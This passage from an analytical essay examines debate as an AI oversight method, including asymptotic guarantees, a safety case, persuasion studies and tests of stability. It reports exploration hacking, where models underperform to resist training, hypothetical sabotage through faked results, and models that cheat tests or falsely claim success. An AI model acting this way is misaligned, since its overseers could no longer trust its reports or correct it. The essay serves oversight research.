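In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned language models to underperform on particular tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring out the hidden ability. The models successfully resisted in tests of biosecurity and AI research while still performing well on related tasks. Because the researchers had trained the models to resist, the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour arises by itself. But they also found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information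 about their training. The models did so more often when they had picked up that information indirectly from their surroundings.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect the problem in debate. Researchers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back a much better strategy. They could also sample many arguments from a model they trust and estimate how much a debater would gain by exploring more. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to turn such tests into a reliable guarantee, and strongly expect that researchers will also need new methods for examining a model's internals.

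### What an asymptotic guarantee would provide

UK AISI's answer to these worries is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system that meets some specification, given enough resources such as training time, good human data and model capacity. For debate, the specification might be that the system answers no more than a fraction ε of questions incorrectly.

Pfau presented asymptotic guarantees as a middle ground between two other approaches. One is to test a model on as many datasets as possible, but researchers can't cover every case in advance. The other is full verification, which means proving that a particular model will behave safely on any input, and that looks too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a claim about the training game. Theorists prove that debaters at equilibrium are honest, and experimenters gather evidence that the actual debaters have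 reached equilibrium.

A formal proof is attractive because researchers don't have to think of every trick a dishonest debater might use. If the proof applies, no trick can give a dishonest debater an advantage at equilibrium. An experiment covers only the tricks its models find.

But "enough" resources may be more than anyone can provide, and a proof of this kind need not specify the amount. Resolution acknowledges that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. A theorem whose conditions were only roughly true would give a developer some confidence, but it is hard to say how much, since a small departure from the conditions could matter a great deal.

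### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on a project that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through prover-estimator debate and continue training it during use.

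The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What needs proof | What needs data or expert judgment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium | Learning has levelled off and the agent isn't avoiding better strategies | Nobody can yet rule out exploration hacking |
| An agent that plays well is mostly correct | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Judges make few systematic errors, and arguments are stable | Human judgment may be wrong in ways researchers can't see |
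| The agent stays mostly correct in use | A mathematical limit on the harm done between rounds of training | The developers retrain every copy often enough | The claim fails if a single error could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many errors to expect | Experts work out how many bad actions sabotage would take | Errors could add up if the agent coordinated across runs |

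The claim about correctness needs indirect support because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine an enormous debate that explores every argument and counterargument, with simulated human judges ruling on each path. They assume that this would usually find the truth, though the debate would be far too large to run. Theorists then have to prove that an ordinary debate, which follows only one path, reaches nearly the same result, and experimenters have to find out whether the human judgments are good enough.

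The claim about harm addresses the problem of chosen errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error will be as damaging as possible, then restrict the agent so that serious damage would require many errors. Suppose a run contains 2,000 actions, the agent gets 0.1% of them wrong, and sabotage would require 50 bad actions. The agent makes only two errors per run on average, far too few for sabotage.

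An average is weak protection against an agent that can choose when to make errors, though. The agent could make 50 errors in one run out of 25 and none in the others, and still average two per run. The sketch therefore also has a version of the model, trained as a checker, debate the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate won't help much if the same flaw fools the judge each time.

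Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It covers a system only slightly more capable than people, in a setting where no single mistake is disastrous. The argument centres on theory but also depends heavily on data. Two of its four claims would be unconvincing without experiments on training and on human judges, however good the proofs were. The safety case therefore supports using theory to choose experiments more than it supports doing fewer of them.

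### Irving and Barnes on what counts as success

In comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving criticized later oversight experiments as too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The problem is partly statistical. Suppose dishonest debaters can win an extra 5% of debates through obfuscation. The main comparison at New York University included 154 debates between people, and judges were right 84% of the time. In a study of that size, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 3 percentage points, so a 5-point loss would be easy to miss.

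The same loss would be obvious if judges were normally right 99% of the time, because they would make one or two mistakes in 154 debates and obfuscation would add seven or eight more. This helps explain why Beth Barnes wanted well-trained judges and very reliable verdicts, not just a significant gain over a baseline. With a standard that high, researchers have to explain each wrong verdict. Irving agreed, and said this standard had distinguished her experiments at OpenAI from some later ones.

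Her standard is better for finding faults than for certifying that a method is safe. To be 95% confident that judges are right at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 300 debates without a mistake. For 99.9%, they would need about 3,000. If a judge spent an hour on each debate, as in the physics experiments, those 3,000 debates would take 3,000 hours of skilled work. Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the sample, and a capable debater might lie only on other questions.

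Better judges also won't reveal obfuscated arguments if the questions give debaters no opportunity to make them. A debater has little reason to build an argument with hundreds of steps when one quotation from a story settles the question.

In the same discussion, Pfau suggested a dataset that would require subtler arguments. The debaters read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct. To win, the honest debater has to persuade the judge that the textbook would use another proof, perhaps because it is more natural or clearer. Researchers can look up the answer, but the argument depends on mathematical taste. Pfau didn't know what independent pieces of evidence would look like in such a debate, which makes it a useful test of whether stable arguments exist outside tidy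 examples.

### How easily can AI persuade people?

Most human judges in debate experiments faced either human debaters or models that were not especially good at lying. Future judges may face much more persuasive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, who included world-championship debaters. This was true even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

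These results suggest that trials with human debaters put too little pressure on judges, so a protocol that works when students lie may not work when a model does. They don't show that liars would win debates. Each AI system was trying to persuade somebody without an AI opponent to answer it, which is more like consultancy than debate, where both sides would have the same advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that coached experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from providing large amounts of information quickly. Limits on pace and length may therefore protect human judges, much as word limits protected the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs.

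A judge may also stop evaluating the arguments and trust the more capable system. This deference can look accurate while models are mostly truthful. *Confirmation bias* recommends testing whether an oversight method does better than deference, and whether the method's benefits grow as problems get harder and models more capable.

### Could each generation judge the next?

Experimenters have a strong reply to the worry about superhuman systems. If each generation of models judges the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, debate only has to work between a model and a somewhat better one, which is roughly what their experiment tested. An unaided person would never have to judge a superintelligence. Researchers could also repeat the test with each generation and change the rules if debate began to fail.

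The reply depends on a prediction about how developers will work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and accept that debate could fail in different ways if a person or a much weaker trusted model had to judge a superhuman system.

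The experiments' reliance on mathematics is a more serious limitation. Researchers can repeat the test with each generation of models, but only on problems whose answers they know. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one in open-ended research or on questions of value. Kenton and colleagues say the most important question their work leaves open is whether debate's benefits extend beyond checkable tasks.

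Mathematics may have been an unfairly hard test, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer might still have been right, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to find out. Debate could do better on tasks where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

Bowkis and his co-authors object to relying on a chain of AI generations. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to show that the next is safe. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%. If mistakes are not independent, a flaw shared by every generation could go unnoticed in all ten assessments. More research would not help if all of it rested on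 the same false assumption.

They also note that people can still catch much of the bad behaviour in current models. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Their developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. They won't know the right answer in advance when they ask a model whether its successor is safe.

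But the debate safety case relies on much the same step-by-step strategy. Buhl and colleagues hope that slightly superhuman systems under tight restrictions can do the research needed to make stronger ones safe. Theorists and experimenters therefore largely agree about moving in small steps, but disagree about whether good results at one step are enough to justify the next, or whether developers also need a principled reason to expect the results to hold.

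### Can researchers test the assumptions now?

Experimenters can also reply that they don't need a superhuman model to test the assumptions behind a proof. To measure stability, for example, researchers could shift each estimated probability in an argument by a few percentage points and count how often the conclusion changes. UK AISI's list of open problems includes this test, with people and AI systems as subjects. The list also calls for trials of prover-estimator debate, a dataset for finding obfuscated arguments, and models deliberately trained to hack exploration.

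UK AISI describes a tougher test in which one team trains a model to pursue a bad goal, a second team applies an oversight method without knowing what the first team did, and researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. Bowkis and his co-authors suggest using completed research projects that are too recent to appear in a model's training data. These projects involve difficult judgments whose outcomes are now known, so they could extend experiments well beyond mathematics. Both proposals address much of the complaint that current tests are too easy.

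Experiments on today's models don't remove the need to extrapolate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) tried to measure directly how far an oversight method rewards truth. They compared the judge's confidence in an agent that argued for the right answer with its confidence in one that argued for the wrong answer. If these are 80% and 60%, the agent's advantage from telling the truth is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In debates, this advantage tended to be larger for agents that were better at earning high scores, which is what one would hope to see as models improve.

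Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used only 100 school-level arithmetic problems and one judge model in their trial. They warn that the trend might not continue with superhuman models, and that the method might work only where correct answers are available. Their experiment also depends on models pretending to be dishonest when told to.

Tests of stability have a similar problem, because the result depends on who is arguing. In her exchange with Irving, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have made more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. If so, a test with weak debaters could make stable arguments look rarer than they are. But stronger debaters might make longer and more fragile arguments, so a good result today could be just as misleading.

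### Does a proof leave the same gap?

A theorem about a protocol also leaves a large gap between the evidence and the system that has to be safe if nobody has trained a capable model to play that protocol. Theorists concede much of this. Resolution describes its planned proofs as toy proofs that experiments could always supplement, and says that debate would be useless if practical training could not reach its safe equilibria. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training can find those equilibria. Efficient methods for finding them exist for games small enough to write out in a table, but a debate in ordinary language is too large for that.

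Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", at least for deciding which lines of automated research are promising. As a general rule, that overstates the value of proofs. Experiments that ask the wrong kind of question might reveal nothing about obfuscated arguments, but a proof that left them out wouldn't either. Irving himself told 80,000 Hours that experiments had revealed the problem first.

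Theory still has an advantage here. Theorists can list the assumptions that might be false and give them to experimenters to test, whereas experimenters can't list the strategies that no model has yet tried. This advantage holds only if the list of assumptions is complete.

The prover-estimator protocol shows how a theorist can lose track of something experimenters already knew. In the physics debates, cross-examination gave some protection against ambiguous phrases, and Buhl and colleagues point out that the protocol lacks this protection. A prover could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might never notice. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will defend against both obfuscated arguments and shifting definitions.
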